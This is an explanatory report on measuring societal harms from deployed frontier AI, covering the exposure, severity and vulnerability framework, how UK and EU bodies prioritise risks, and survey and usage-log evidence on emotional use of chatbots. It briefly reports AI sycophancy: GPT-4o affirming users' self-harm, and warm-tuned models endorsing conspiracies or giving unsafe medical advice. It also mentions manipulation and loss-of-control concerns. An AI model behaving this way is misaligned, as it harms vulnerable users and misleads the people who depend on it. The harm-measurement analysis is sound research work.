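# Measuring societal harms from deployed frontier AI: exposure, severity and vulnerability

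## What exposure, severity and vulnerability mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies deploy these models by releasing them to the public, businesses or governments, and people use them for work, advice, companionship and sometimes crime. Societal harm is harm to people and institutions from the use of AI across a society, including small harms that matter only because there are so many of them.

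The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is one of the main bodies trying to measure societal harms from AI. Its paper *Navigating the uncharted* (2025) argues that the greatest risks from new technologies have mostly come from how people deploy and adopt them, and rarely from the technology itself. It also acknowledges that reliable data on how people use advanced AI, and to what effect, do not yet exist. Filling that gap involves measuring three things: how many people encounter a danger (exposure), how bad each harm is (severity), and who is least able to withstand it (vulnerability).

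### Why a test of a model does not measure harm

Researchers usually test a model by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, and scoring the answers. The score describes the model, but harm also depends on who is asking, what they do with the answer, and what could prevent a bad answer from having consequences.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, calculates the expected loss from failures by multiplying three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and hurts someone, and the size of the resulting loss. A benchmark mostly provides evidence about the first factor. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and a pharmacist notices, the system has failed without causing harm. Harm can also occur without a failure, since a model that writes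 a fluent, courteous email for a fraudster has worked as designed. Srivastava has not tested the method on real deployments, but the distinction between failure and harm does not depend on such a test.

Benchmark scores can miss dangerous behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al.) adds that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. It gives the example of OpenAI's tests in April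 2025, which reportedly failed to catch how far GPT-4o would go in agreeing with users. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tests how the safety of the same answer varies with the user's vulnerability. Three language models answered questions on health and personal finance modelled on real Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable users had a combination of problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then scored each answer twice for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for the user in the profile. For highly vulnerable users the score fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe), while for users with low vulnerability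 it stayed level or rose. Adding up to five personal facts to the question, so that the model could adapt its answer, did not fully close the gap. No panel of human experts checked the scores, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A low score is also a prediction of harm, not an observed injury.

Tests can also overstate harm. A model may comply with a criminal request but provide only what the criminal could have found with a web search. The useful measure is therefore uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with AI than with the means they already had.

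### The three quantities and the sum that joins them

A standard definition of risk in safety engineering is the probability that harm occurs, combined with how severe it is. The definition comes from the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI. Estimating harm across a society also requires counting the people exposed to the danger and allowing for the differences between them.

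- **Exposure** is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which a given harm could occur.
- **Severity** is how bad one occurrence of the harm is, in money, health, rights or lives.
- **Vulnerability** is how likely a person, group or system is to suffer harm after exposure, or how badly.

A fourth term links them. Harm per exposure is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions on which they could have happened. A vulnerable group has a higher harm per exposure than other people, or a higher severity, or both. Total harm $H$ is then a sum over groups $g$, where $E$ is exposure, $r$ is harm per exposure and $S$ is severity:

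$$H = \sum_g E_g \times r_g \times S_g$$

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar sum for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, add the results across routes of attack, and subtract the same total for a world without AI. Everyday harms need the same subtraction, since people lost money to fraud long before chatbots existed.

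This example uses invented numbers to show how the sum behaves. A chatbot has 10 million users. Of these, 2% (200,000 people) are vulnerable to some harm and suffer it at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes 200 cases a year. The other 9.8 million suffer it at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, which makes 98. The vulnerable 2% therefore bear about two thirds of the 298 cases. The average rate, about 3 in 100,000, understates their risk by a factor of more than 30 and overstates everyone else's by a factor of about three.

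| Change (invented figures) | Cases prevented | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Halve exposure in both groups | 149 | 149 |
| Halve the vulnerable group's rate of harm | 100 | 198 |
| Halve everyone else's rate of harm | 49 | 249 |

Halving exposure prevents the most cases, but five million people have to give up the chatbot, roughly 33,600 for each case prevented. Halving the vulnerable group's rate prevents two thirds as many cases and lets everyone keep using the chatbot, but it requires finding the 200,000 people in that group and knowing how to protect them. The effect of lower exposure also depends on who stops using the chatbot. If all five million come from the less vulnerable group, halving exposure prevents only 50 cases.

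So far every case has counted the same. If a case costs a vulnerable person £5,000 and anyone else £1,000, the total loss is £1,098,000, and the vulnerable 2% bear 91% of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites platform data suggesting that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. This figure estimates how many vulnerable people use the chatbot, not how many it has harmed, and the report found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. It also cites research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use chatbots more, which would mean that exposure and vulnerability rise together. If the vulnerable 2% in the invented example each held three times as many conversations as other users, they would account for nearly 6% of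 all conversations. An analyst therefore has to decide early whether to count people or conversations.

The sum has two further weaknesses. First, it requires severity to be a number. Srivastava refuses to put a monetary value on harms such as lost dignity or lost trust and add them to financial harms, and it is more honest to total these harms separately. Second, the sum treats cases as independent. If thousands of firms rely on the same model and it fails for all of them on the same day, the damage may far exceed the sum of the separate failures.

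### How other authors use the same words

Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary, and some of the differences change what a number means. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the definitions above. It defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and keeps it separate from the harm itself, to distinguish a more dangerous system from one that more people use.

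*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats exposure as part of vulnerability. In this Delphi study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over several rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The study divides vulnerability into exposure, which is how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them, and sensitivity, which is how much the actor would suffer if the danger materialised. Vulnerability in the sum above is closer to the study's sensitivity. Multiplying a vulnerability rating from this study by a number of users would therefore count exposure twice.

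Severity also means different things in the Delphi study and the harm sum. The Delphi study's five-point scale rates the whole outcome for society, up to "catastrophic", which can mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the harm sum, severity is the harm from a single occurrence. A fraud that costs one victim $500 is minor under both definitions. A million such frauds cost $500 million, which falls in the Delphi scale's second-highest band, but severity in the harm sum stays the same because each victim still loses $500.

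Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, assess whole countries and use vulnerability only for the background conditions that predispose a society to harm, such as poverty or weak public services. They separate it from coping capacity (the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock, such as emergency services) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the danger over the longer term). They acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. They considered removing the overlap by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided this was too hard to put into practice. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) defines the terms differently, with exposure as whatever the source of harm might affect and vulnerability as one factor that determines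 severity.

The word exposure has one more meaning at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the heading "Harm Exposure", CSET sorts harms by how close they are to having happened:

- **Occurred** harms have definitely happened. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, after its software had been slow to recognise a person crossing outside a crosswalk.
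- **Probable** harms come from a known weakness in a system already in use, with identifiable people at risk. CSET's example is a fake video of Barack Obama that the director Jordan Peele made in 2018 as a warning, before political deepfakes spread.
- **Implied** harms have supporting evidence but no confirmed link to a deployed system. In a 2020 study, an AI that researchers had built from commonly used X-ray data underdiagnosed some groups of patients.
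- **Speculative** harms depend on systems or conditions that do not exist, such as an American AI launching nuclear weapons by accident.

These classes separate harms that have occurred from harms that might occur, and only harms that have occurred can be used to calculate an observed rate. The classes don't show how large a harm is. CSET's AI Harm Framework also divides harms into tangible and intangible ones, but its summary leaves severity and spread to future versions.

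### What each kind of evidence can reach

No single method measures exposure, severity and vulnerability together. Surveys that ask people what they use and what has happened to them measure exposure well, and vulnerability too when they record age, health or income. Their measures of severity depend on what people remember and will admit. AI companies' usage logs count conversations far more precisely and may show signs of distress, but they don't record what happens after a conversation ends, and outside researchers seldom get to see them.

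Incident records include police reports, complaints and incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms drawn mostly from the news. They show how severe particular cases were and set a minimum for how many there have been. They don't count how often AI is used overall, so they can't give a rate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rising count may mean more harm per use, more use, or just more reporting.

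Scripted tests put prepared requests to a model. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes one in which researchers wrote questions asking for help with crimes, reworded them to make a larger set, and ran them on several models. A language model then graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This measures how often a model complies, which is one component of harm per exposure. AISI acknowledges that the tests covered only text, allowed a single exchange, and did not measure whether the help was useful.

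Randomised trials assign people by lot to use an AI system or do without it, so any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is due to the AI. They are the best source for harm per exposure, and for vulnerability if enough vulnerable people take part. Uplift studies of criminal or dangerous tasks are often randomised trials. But these trials work badly for rare harms. In the invented population above, a trial that gave the chatbot to 1,000 ordinary users for a year would record 0.03 cases on average. It would almost certainly record none, and a result of none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, a hundred times the real average.

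Experts can judge all three quantities, even for harms that have never occurred, but their judgements measure belief. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts think and are not calibrated frequencies of events.

### Percentage points and intervals

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. Halving the vulnerable group's rate in the example takes it from 0.1% to 0.05%, a fall of 50 percent but only 0.05 percentage points. For the warm-sounding models, an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points means that a model that used to err on 10% of questions would now err on 20% to 40%.

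Estimates usually come with a range, such as a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the analyst's starting assumptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers follow 20,000 vulnerable users for a year and find 20 cases. The best estimate is 1 in 1,000. If the researchers began with no view about the rate, the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.5 in 1,000, so there could plausibly be between 130 and 310 cases among all 200,000 vulnerable users.

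A 95% confidence interval is written like a credible interval but defined differently. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. Saeri and colleagues report confidence intervals, such as 16.9% to 26.4% around an average expert estimate of 21.5%. That range shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of experts, but it would be just as narrow if the whole profession were wrong in the same direction. Credible intervals have the same limitation. If the 20,000 users in the invented study had volunteered for it, and the people in the worst state had not taken part, the true rate could be well above 1.5 in 1,000.

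## Which societal risks governments and research bodies treat as high-impact

Official bodies differ on which harms to measure. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes two approaches. Technical approaches focus on whether a model is reliable, secure and does as instructed, which researchers often test in a laboratory before release. Sociotechnical approaches hold that safety also depends on where and how people use the model. Bodies that take a technical approach tend to list dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, while those that take a sociotechnical approach tend to list effects on people, such as lost jobs or bad medical decisions. AISI combines elements of both approaches.

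### How AISI chooses its risks

In its 2025 research agenda, AISI says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and problems that a government research body is well placed to help solve. Of the agenda's six domains, cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skill that could also help someone make a weapon) and autonomous systems are mainly about what models can do. The other three, criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence, are closer to the everyday harms that follow deployment.

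AISI's criminal misuse programme works with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security bodies to map how criminals might use frontier models against people in the UK. It looks for help beyond what criminals can already get from the ordinary internet or the dark web. AISI says it is uncertain which kinds of crime AI will expand most. It plans to compare the help that models give on long tasks with what people manage using internet search. It also plans to work with developers and police to study the requests that criminals actually make. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, published in July 2025, lists cybercrime, social engineering and impersonation scams as existing criminal uses of AI.

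The societal resilience programme was new in 2025. It concentrates on sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people may encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it. This widens the meaning of exposure, because a patient whose hospital relies on a model is exposed without ever opening a chatbot, and a survey of chatbot users would miss that patient. AISI plans to model large-scale risks including:

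- widespread overreliance on AI
- instability in markets or communications when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) interact
- harm to health or security from unreliable output
- economic instability from changes in the labour market
- failures in critical national infrastructure that has AI built into it
- the effects of AI-generated content spread on a mass scale

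The human influence programme mostly runs laboratory studies with volunteers. It covers deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. Surveys are poorly suited to studying subtle influence because people can't report what they didn't notice. In one of the programme's studies, a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting, without knowing whether that player has been told to lie. A chatbot can play either role, so the researchers can compare how well chatbots and people deceive and detect deception.

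In July 2025 AISI's Societal Resilience Team published a shorter list. To get onto it, a risk had to pass three tests: AISI wanted risks that current or near-term frontier systems make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team could feasibly track, monitor and mitigate. It started with four:

- **Critical overreliance** is dependence on AI for decisions in systems such as energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications, where a mistake could cause accidents or widespread failures.
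- **Emotional dependence** is an unhealthy attachment to AI with human-like features, which can also leave users open to manipulation. AISI is most concerned about young people and vulnerable groups.
- **Fraud and crime** covers the use of AI to make scams more convincing and to run them faster and on a larger scale.
- **Financial system instability** is the danger that AI agents making connected decisions in markets will increase volatility and bring on a crash or a liquidity crisis, in which firms cannot raise cash when they need it.

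The team also wants to monitor AI's effects on the information ecosystem and the labour market, and its use in education, healthcare and justice. These subjects are on a watch list, which ranks below the four priorities.

The priorities include both current and possible harms. Criminals already use AI for fraud, whereas AISI says AI agents could cause a market crash. AISI also puts no number on "serious", so an outsider cannot check whether a risk passed the second test or by how much. The July post does, however, set out work that would measure two of the quantities in the harm sum. It would measure exposure by mapping which sectors, tasks and groups use AI, including unapproved uses, and vulnerability by studying which groups and systems are most at risk and why.

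Job adverts give a more recent picture. An advert from when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute lists the Societal Impacts team's core topics as crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering. The team's June 2026 advert, *Research Engineer*, covers the same topics but organises them around how frontier AI is coming to influence beliefs, decisions and behaviour, and where that influence threatens autonomy and wellbeing. The typical projects it lists include building datasets "to monitor risk exposure and severity".

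AISI refers to vulnerability more often in its other work, but it uses the term in different senses that need separate measurements. The human influence programme studies people's vulnerability to persuasion. An earlier grants programme on systemic safety concerned the vulnerability of critical infrastructure, which AISI distinguished from a model's ability to support an attack.

AISI's most prominent recent warning was about loss of control. Its directors wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In one, the directors warned that companies are using AI to build their next models, which appears to be speeding up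 development. In the other, they said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from fuller reporting or victims getting better at recognising the use of AI.

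### How the other official lists differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control. Systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy, with overreliance and AI companions treated as autonomy risks. This is the broadest of the main lists, but it has no separate chapters on the environment, privacy or copyright, which the 2025 edition had.

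The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, to mean a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Misuse can therefore be a systemic risk under the Act, whereas the International Report puts it in a separate category.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide published in July 2025 for complying with the AI Act, lists four systemic risks that developers of these models should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition excludes a scam against one pensioner or a user's attachment to a companion chatbot. Under the Code, developers should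 also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public mental health, but they make the first judgement about whether such a risk is systemic.

The narrowest list comes from industry. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the safety frameworks of the forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These frameworks are company policies for handling extreme risks, and they suit risks with four features:

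1. The model makes the danger worse than existing tools such as search engines do.
2. The harm could be severe and large in scale, which the forum illustrates with tens of billions of dollars in economic damage.
3. There is a credible route to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
4. The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to reverse once something triggers it.

Three domains have growing support among Frontier Model Forum members: advanced cyberattacks, advanced autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each member's framework covers at least two. The list does not include fraud, dependence, overreliance or loss of information trust. The Forum does not call these risks unimportant, and it notes that many developers have broader policies for other risks. It argues that extreme risks need unusual measures, such as halting a release, because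 there may be no time to react after the harm begins.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, starts from legal rights and concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee considers AI in general, and some of these systems are probably built for a single purpose, which partly explains why such harms do not appear on lists about frontier models. This explanation will become weaker as companies and public bodies use general-purpose models for the same decisions.

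| Harm | AISI, July 2025 | International Report, 2026 | EU Code's four named risks | Frontier Model Forum's three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals | Priority | Yes | No | No |
| Emotional dependence | Priority | Yes | No | No |
| Overreliance | Priority, for critical systems | Yes | No | No |
| Mass manipulation or damage to information trust | Watch list | Yes | Yes, for manipulation | No |
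| Job losses | Watch list | Yes | No | No |
| Discrimination | Not named | No separate chapter | No | No |
| Environmental cost | Not named | No separate chapter | No | No |

### Who evaluates the neglected impacts

Researchers outside the companies do study discrimination and environmental impact. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared what developers publish when they release a model with what developers and others publish later. They collected 186 release reports and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 from developers who tested their own models alongside other companies'. They also interviewed 10 people from commercial and non-profit developers.

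The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little detail about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

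Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Third parties also scored higher in all seven subjects in a statistical model that allowed for differences between providers and countries. Their estimated odds of a more detailed report were about 9 to 106 times higher, depending on the subject.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers built their sample. They searched for third-party evaluations of these subjects and kept only the peer-reviewed papers, but also included leaderboards and some papers that team members had suggested. They included release reports with or without such evaluations. A paper about bias will almost always say something detailed about bias, while a release report can easily score 0. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers publish little, but weaker evidence that outsiders cover the field well, because it does not count the models and subjects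 that no outsider studied. Reuel and colleagues also scored how fully each source described its evaluation without judging whether the evaluation was sound.

Third parties also depend on information that only developers have. An outsider can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but cannot find out how much electricity its training used or what the company paid its data labellers. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing about those conditions either.

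Little of this work overlaps with AISI's list, and none of the seven subjects is fraud, emotional dependence, overreliance or financial instability. The researchers deliberately left out effects on people and society after deployment, such as changes in trust, inequality and employment, because these depend on how people use a model. Their result therefore covers only the properties of models and the costs of making them, not how well anyone measures the harms AISI prioritises. A developer with a perfect score in the study might still not know how many users had become dependent on its chatbot.

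### The objection that tracking favours sudden harms

AISI's third test, that a risk be feasible to track and mitigate, may keep slow or diffuse harms off the list, however large they become, if researchers choose the harms that are easiest to follow. Fraud leaves bank records and a market crash shows up in prices, but there is no comparable event to track when a pupil learns a little less each year because a chatbot does the homework.

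The July 2025 post offers some support for this. AISI opens it with harms that are already emerging, including fraud, chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm, and AI tools that undermine learning in schools. Yet AISI puts education on the watch list. It does not explain why, but another part of government may simply be better placed to study schools. AISI also narrowed its focus on overreliance. The research agenda lists "widespread human overreliance", which could include the gradual loss of skill among millions of office workers, while the July priority covers critical decisions in places such as energy grids, where a failure would be hard to miss.

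The test does not exclude all slow harms. Emotional dependence can develop over months and may have no clear beginning, yet it is one of the four priorities. The test also has a decent practical justification, because a small team that takes on a harm nobody can measure may produce only opinions and have no way to tell whether a remedy worked.

The objection is stronger against the industry list, whose fourth feature is designed to favour sudden or irreversible harm. In an invented case, poor AI advice costs each of 50 million adults £40 a year, which adds up to £2 billion a year and £20 billion over a decade. Under the UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, an event is catastrophic if it does tens of billions of pounds of damage or kills more than 1,000 people. The bad advice would eventually do comparable damage, but it would fall outside the company frameworks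 because it never becomes a single event and people could correct it at any point.

Whether a harm can be tracked also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In Reuel and colleagues' sample, the average score for reporting environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the fall reflects a change in the mix of companies, but reporting also declined within individual companies, and many developers that had reported these costs stopped doing so. One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If a government selected only risks it could already track, companies could shorten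 its list by publishing less.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, left out unemployment and environmental impact. AISI's research agenda may explain why, since it prioritises severe harms, threats to national security and problems where a government research body has an advantage. These criteria explain the omission of environmental impact fairly well, because engineers can measure a data centre's electricity and water use without testing an AI model. They are a weaker explanation for leaving out unemployment, because the agenda includes economic instability from labour market changes among the large-scale risks to model.

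Unemployment also shows that "feasible to track" combines two problems, counting a harm and tracing it to AI. Governments have counted unemployed people for decades, but it is difficult to work out how many lost their jobs because of AI. Fraud is also hard to trace to AI, since a police report may record the loss without showing whether the criminal used a chatbot, yet fraud is a priority, unlike the labour market. The tracking test would be easier to defend if AISI said separately, for each risk, how well it can do each task.

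### How much harm is acceptable

A list of priorities helps researchers decide where to look, but it does not define when a harm is large enough for a government to act on. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The MPs argue that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. AISI is not a regulator, and the choice involves values as well as evidence.

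Companies face a version of this problem when they set thresholds for extreme risks. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can compare its model with a fixed standard from a past date or with the existing risk given the other models available. A fixed standard is clear, but it may hold back a careful company while less careful competitors continue. A moving baseline avoids that problem but permits "risk creep". For example, under a hypothetical rule that lets each new model add 2% to the existing risk, 20 releases could raise the risk by about 49% without any company breaking the rule.

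A government could limit either the rate of everyday harms or their total number. A limit of one serious case a year for every 100,000 users would allow 100 cases a year for a chatbot with 10 million users and 10,000 for one with a billion. A cap on the total would stop the number of permitted cases from growing with the number of users, but it could penalise a popular chatbot that is safer per user than its smaller rivals.

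A limit on the average rate would also not protect the people most at risk. The invented population from the previous section would comfortably meet a limit of 5 cases in 100,000, even though its vulnerable 2% are harmed at twenty times that rate. To protect them, the government would have to set a separate limit for vulnerable users, and someone would have to measure how often they are harmed.

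## Surveys and usage records: how many people are exposed

The broadest measure of exposure is the number of people who use a chatbot. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. In February, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million weekly users. Most of these people will never encounter a given harm. To estimate how many do, researchers either ask people what they use AI for or examine computer records.

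### What people say they do

AISI asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults how often they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), 33% had done so at least once, including 8% who did so weekly and another 4% who did so daily, which means 12% used AI this way at least weekly. In a sample of this size, sampling error could easily move the 33% by two percentage points in either direction and the 4% by nearly one. Four percent of the UK's roughly 55 million adults is about 2.2 million people.

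Most of them were not using apps designed for companionship. AISI's breakdown is 58% for general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, 26% for voice assistants such as Alexa, 9% for chatbots inside other apps or games, 5% for companion apps such as Character.AI and 2% for anything else. AISI presents these as shares of the people who had used AI in this way, but they are probably shares of all the products named, because respondents could name several and the figures add up to exactly 100%. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same survey and puts general-purpose AI at 68%. The two figures could both be right if the average user named about 1.2 products. On either figure, a regulator who looked only at companion apps would miss most of the exposure.

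The survey was also the entry questionnaire for a trial in which participants agreed to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. People who sign up for that may like chatbots more than other people of the same age and sex do. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from AI, so if the trial attracted too many heavy users, the 33% is too high. The odds of having sought companionship or support also fell by about 2% with each year of age, which puts a 60-year-old's odds at less than half those of a 20-year-old.

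The wording of the question can change the answer even more. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey from September 2026, 20.2% of respondents had used an AI companion at least once, and about 9% used one at least weekly. AISI's figures imply that only about 2% of adults had used a companion app in the previous year. Use of companion apps may have grown between the two surveys, but the 20.2% also includes people who last used a companion more than a year earlier, and some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion.

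*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found a similar gap within a single group of chatbot users. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Among participants who donated their chat histories and had not chosen companionship as their main reason, 47.8% had had at least one companion-like conversation. These percentages don't apply to the general public, but they suggest that a single survey question can miss a lot of emotional use.

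AISI asked how often people used AI for support, not whether it harmed them. The 33% includes people who once told Alexa about a bad day as well as people who can't sleep without talking to a chatbot. It also includes people whom AI helped.

### Posts during an outage

AISI looked for signs of dependence by studying what users do when a companion app stops working. Over several days, it followed a Reddit forum of about 2.5 million users about Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. During an outage on 10 June 2025, posting rose more than thirtyfold from its usual rate of about 33 posts an hour, and many of the posts were negative. Many posters described withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some said they were losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities.

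The outage almost certainly caused the surge, since users had no control over when it happened. But customers also complain when a bank's app or an online game goes down, and AISI does not compare the surge with the response to such outages. The descriptions of withdrawal suggest dependence more strongly than the number of posts does.

The posts cannot show how common dependence is. A thirtyfold rise means about 1,000 posts an hour, so at most about one forum user in 2,500 was posting in any given hour. The others may have been upset but silent, or may not have noticed. People who join a forum about an app are also likely to care about it more than its other users do.

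### What the companies' logs record

OpenAI can study usage from users' messages instead of relying on what users remember. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers never read the messages. They checked the model's classifications against human judgements on a public set of chatbot conversations.

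Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. An earlier ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders gathered examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people rarely post about routine uses such as shortening an email. Chatterji and colleagues argue that his sample was probably unrepresentative.

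One company's users don't represent another's, though. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while a study by Anthropic found that it made up 33% of the Claude conversations that might relate to an occupation. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic excluded other conversations, but the two chatbots also attract different people.

OpenAI's sample left out:

- users who gave their age as under 18
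- people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- deleted conversations
- accounts that OpenAI had banned or that were no longer active
- business, enterprise and education accounts

Many of these exclusions protect privacy, but they may also leave out a disproportionate share of the harm. Users may delete the conversations they most regret, and banned accounts are likely to include fraudsters. Neither OpenAI's sample nor AISI's survey includes teenagers, although AISI is especially concerned about emotional dependence among young people. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that up to 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions.

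The model could also assign only one category to each message. Someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a text to a former partner may be looking for comfort, but the model would probably class the request as writing. The 1.9% therefore probably underestimates emotional use, as the forced-choice survey question did.

### How a third of people can send 2% of messages

A third of UK adults told AISI they had used AI for emotional support, while OpenAI found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. These figures are compatible because AISI counted people and OpenAI counted messages. In July 2025, 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.9% of those were about relationships and personal reflection, the average user sent about one such message every two weeks. If a third of users sent all of them, each would have sent about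 1.5 a week, or 77 a year, and could truthfully have told AISI that they had used AI for emotional support, even though about 94% of their messages were about something else.

AISI's frequency figures allow a rough check on whether the two results are consistent. The table below applies them to 1,000 people, with an assumed number of occasions a week for each answer.

| Answer in AISI's survey | People per 1,000 | Assumed occasions per person per week | Total occasions per week |
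|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 40 | 7 | 280 |
| Every week | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| More than once a month | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Once a month | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Less than once a month | 70 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Never | 670 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 417 occasions a week, two thirds of them from the 40 daily users. A log that counts messages mostly reflects these heavy users, while a survey counts each of them the same as someone who tried it once.

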